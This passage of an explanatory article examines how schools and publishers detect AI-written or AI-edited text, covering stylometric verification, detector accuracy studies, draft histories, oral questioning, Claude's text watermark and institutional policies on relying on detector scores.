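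A student's improvement is harder to allow for. Bassett and colleagues object that once a teacher suspects a student, any gain in clarity or vocabulary can look like proof of AI use, when feedback, illness or a more familiar subject may explain it. A program with a threshold fixed in advance avoids some of this bias because it treats suspected and unsuspected students alike, but it can't tell a student who has improved quickly from one who has hired help. *Investigating Writing Style Development in High School* (2019) used similar methods to track how students' writing changes. It notes that a sudden break in style could point to a ghostwriter, but says its method would probably be worse at finding one than direct verification.

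Students can explain some breaks in style if they know which texts the university has used for comparison. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Casework note* says universities should identify the earlier work so that the student can say whether and how they approached it differently. In the autistic student's case, the panel compared the essay with earlier ones and gave the student a mark of zero. The Adjudicator upheld the complaint, partly because the panel had not shared all the evidence from this comparison. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

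Verification also raises a larger privacy problem than detection. A detector needs one essay, whereas verification needs an archive of work by every student it might be used on, including those never suspected. The Danish essays came from the company behind the country's largest school learning platform, and some contained names and addresses. Some universities object to uploading even a single essay. The University of Glasgow tells staff in its *Learning & Teaching* guidance not to put student work into detectors because this may breach data-protection rules. Dalhousie University in Canada says provincial privacy law and its own policy forbid it, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026). A university could avoid the upload by running the software on its own computers, but it would still have to keep the archive.

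### Text that a person drafted and a model edited

So far, each of the 1,000 essays has had a single author. Now suppose that AI wrote 100, students wrote 600 unaided, and students drafted the other 300 and had a chatbot edit them. Suppose also that the detector flags 40% of the edited essays, close to the share of Gemini-refined abstracts that GPTZero flagged. It will flag 99 AI essays, 120 edited ones and 6 unaided ones. AI had a part in 97% of these 225 essays but wrote only 44% of them from scratch, so a flag is excellent evidence that AI was involved but poor evidence that it wrote the whole essay.

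*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, an August 2026 study by Shan, Lee and Hao, shows that AI editing affects style differently from AI generation, not just less strongly. They had three open models edit 1,000 human texts, including encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and stories, using 31 prompts. Some prompts asked only for better grammar, while others asked for a new structure or added detail. They then compared the 273,420 edited texts with human and AI-generated texts on 14 simple measures of style.

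Two measures accounted for most of the difference between generated and human text. Lexical diversity, the number of different words as a share of all words, was two standard deviations higher in the generated texts. Entropy, which rises when a text spreads its words more evenly over its vocabulary, was one standard deviation higher. Editing raised diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. It mainly reduced the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, a measure that had mattered little for generated text.

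The table shows how well two programs separated each pair of categories. The first used only the 14 measures, and the second was a version of EditLens, which scores the extent of AI editing.

| Pair | AUC, 14 style measures | AUC, EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited or AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human or AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The style measures easily distinguished edited text from generated text but often failed to distinguish it from human text. When Shan and colleagues had a program sort texts as human, generated or edited, it misclassified edited text as human far more often than as generated. Averaging the two programs' scores gave an AUC of at least 0.94 for every pair of categories, so a tool that reports all three is feasible.

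These results are probably better than a teacher could expect. The editing prompts came from EditLens's developers, which may have given EditLens an advantage. The models were also told to change 30%, 50% or 70% of the text, which is heavy editing, and the categories were harder to separate when less had changed. A student's essay in which a chatbot had corrected a few verbs would be much harder to classify.

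Commercial detectors can also detect AI text in mixed documents. NPR describes a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram, the most consistent of them, identified AI use in 37 of the 40 papers that combined human and AI text, and in 37 of the 40 in which a person had rewritten AI text.

But even a perfect three-way verdict wouldn't settle whether Ruth broke a rule. If her school allows AI to correct grammar, "AI-edited" could mean that a chatbot made permitted corrections or that it rewrote her whole argument. Bassett and colleagues argue that the categories are false because students write *with* AI at many stages, and that policies seldom define where assistance ends. A yes-or-no verdict on a jointly written essay may not match any distinction in the school's rules.

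### Drafts, conversations and watermarks

Records of how someone wrote a text provide evidence that doesn't depend on its style. A version history that shows Ruth's essay growing over two weeks, with paragraphs moved and sentences abandoned, fits a human writer much better than one in which 1,500 words appear at once. A sudden block of text doesn't prove cheating, though, since some people write in one program and paste into another.

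Bassett and colleagues note that AI agents can now write and revise a document over time, leaving a revision history that looks human. They say teachers should ask for drafts before the work starts and shouldn't treat missing drafts as an admission of guilt. Turnitin sells software that records typing patterns and pasted text and plays back the drafting process. Constant recording may make students write more cautiously, which is a serious drawback if most of them are honest.

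A teacher can also ask Ruth why she thinks the alliance system mattered more than the naval race, or where she found a particular figure. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* says students may have to explain how they developed an argument and chose their sources. Such questions test whether she understands the essay, which isn't the same as whether she wrote it. A student who has studied a chatbot's essay could do well, and an anxious student might do badly on her own work, especially months later. The Adjudicator advises universities to take that delay into account.

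Oral answers can also mislead the people asking. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem describes a misconduct hearing at which a second-language student mentioned looking up synonyms on Google. The panel took this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The Adjudicator partly upheld the student's complaint. None of this guidance gives error rates for oral questioning, so the method can't go in the same table as the detectors.

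Some evidence can be acted on without deciding whether the student used AI. If Ruth's essay cites a book that doesn't exist, that is misconduct whether she or a chatbot invented it, as Bassett and colleagues note.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey", and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the previous few words determine the pick. The word choices look just as random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they follow the pattern.

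In a simplified version with two equally good words at each point, Claude's text would match the key every time and a person's would match about half the time. A person would match ten choices in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, and twenty about once in a million, so longer passages give stronger evidence. A match depends on the key, so a small vocabulary or a formal style shouldn't by itself make a person's text look watermarked, which is an important advantage over detectors.

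The watermark is a response to European Union rules that took effect in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists it for all the company's current models and many earlier ones, and says that educational organisations can apply to use the detector, which is still in private preview. The detector can't identify text from other companies' models. Text that is very short or heavily rewritten can also contain too little of the pattern to detect, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

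A watermark doesn't solve the problem of jointly written text either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up their own press releases could cause the releases to be marked as AI. Two days later, Anthropic responded to this sort of concern by saying that light proofreading changes so few words that the watermark may not be detectable. In a translation, however, Claude chooses every word. If Ruth writes her essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the English version will carry the watermark even though the argument is entirely hers. According to Anthropic, the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

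### What universities, publishers and detector companies allow

Turnitin tells its customers that a score should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student", according to Mount Royal University. Since July 2024 it has shown an asterisk in place of low scores, because false positives are more common below 20%. Turnitin's help page *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* describes the score as a starting point for a conversation and leaves any finding of misconduct to the instructor.

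Some universities use detectors under similar conditions. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* advises staff to consider using the detector only on texts over 300 words, to focus on scores of 20% or more, and to be careful with assignments that require formulaic writing. The University at Buffalo requires instructors to have additional evidence, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*.

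Washington State University also forbade findings based on a detector alone, and it reported that its review boards dismissed 33% of alleged AI cases between 2023 and 2025 because detection was the only evidence. It cancelled Turnitin's AI detection in February 2026. Vanderbilt, Waterloo, Western and the Australian National University had already stopped using it, and the University of British Columbia never turned it on. Glasgow says misconduct investigations should not rely on detection software at all.

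A working group at Mount Royal recommended in August 2026 that its university follow them. The group's case against the accuracy of detectors rests mainly on tests from 2023 and 2024, which are a poor guide to the best current products. Its other argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that a plagiarism report points to a source that the student and the teacher can both read, while an AI score gives them nothing to check. A student accused because of a score can dispute the detector's general reliability but has no specific claim to answer.

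Courts and ombudsmen are starting to examine how universities use these scores. At Adelphi University in New York, Turnitin gave a student's essay an AI score of 100%, and the university found him in violation of its integrity code. He sued, and in January 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe, the court refused to dismiss his case and ruled against the university's finding of plagiarism. In England and Wales, the Adjudicator doesn't forbid detectors, but says the university has to prove its case, show the student the detector's report and weigh it against other evidence. The university should also consider whether its assumptions about AI writing are unfair to students who are disabled or aren't writing in their first language.

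Glasgow relies instead on academic judgement, including staff members' familiarity with a student's abilities. This is informal authorship verification. Nobody has published its false rejection rate, and it is open to the same bias that Bassett and colleagues describe in comparisons with past work. Replacing a detector with a teacher's impression may therefore leave the risk of false accusations unchanged or increase it.

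Publishers usually face a different question, because many permit some AI use if authors disclose it. Editage, which sells editing services to researchers, says that journals use detectors to screen submissions and sometimes during or after peer review, but that no major publisher treats a score as proof of misconduct. Editors are more concerned about invented references and inconsistent data, which they can check directly.

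Fiction editors often have nothing comparable to check. Neil Clarke of *Clarkesworld* told NPR that suspicious submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". A magazine can turn down a story without proving anything, so it can act on weaker evidence than a university can, although a wrongly rejected writer still loses a sale. Cancelling a signed book contract is closer to a misconduct finding. The Authors Guild warns that an author can lose the contract and their reputation because of a false positive. A publisher considering cancellation has as much reason as a university to ask for drafts first.
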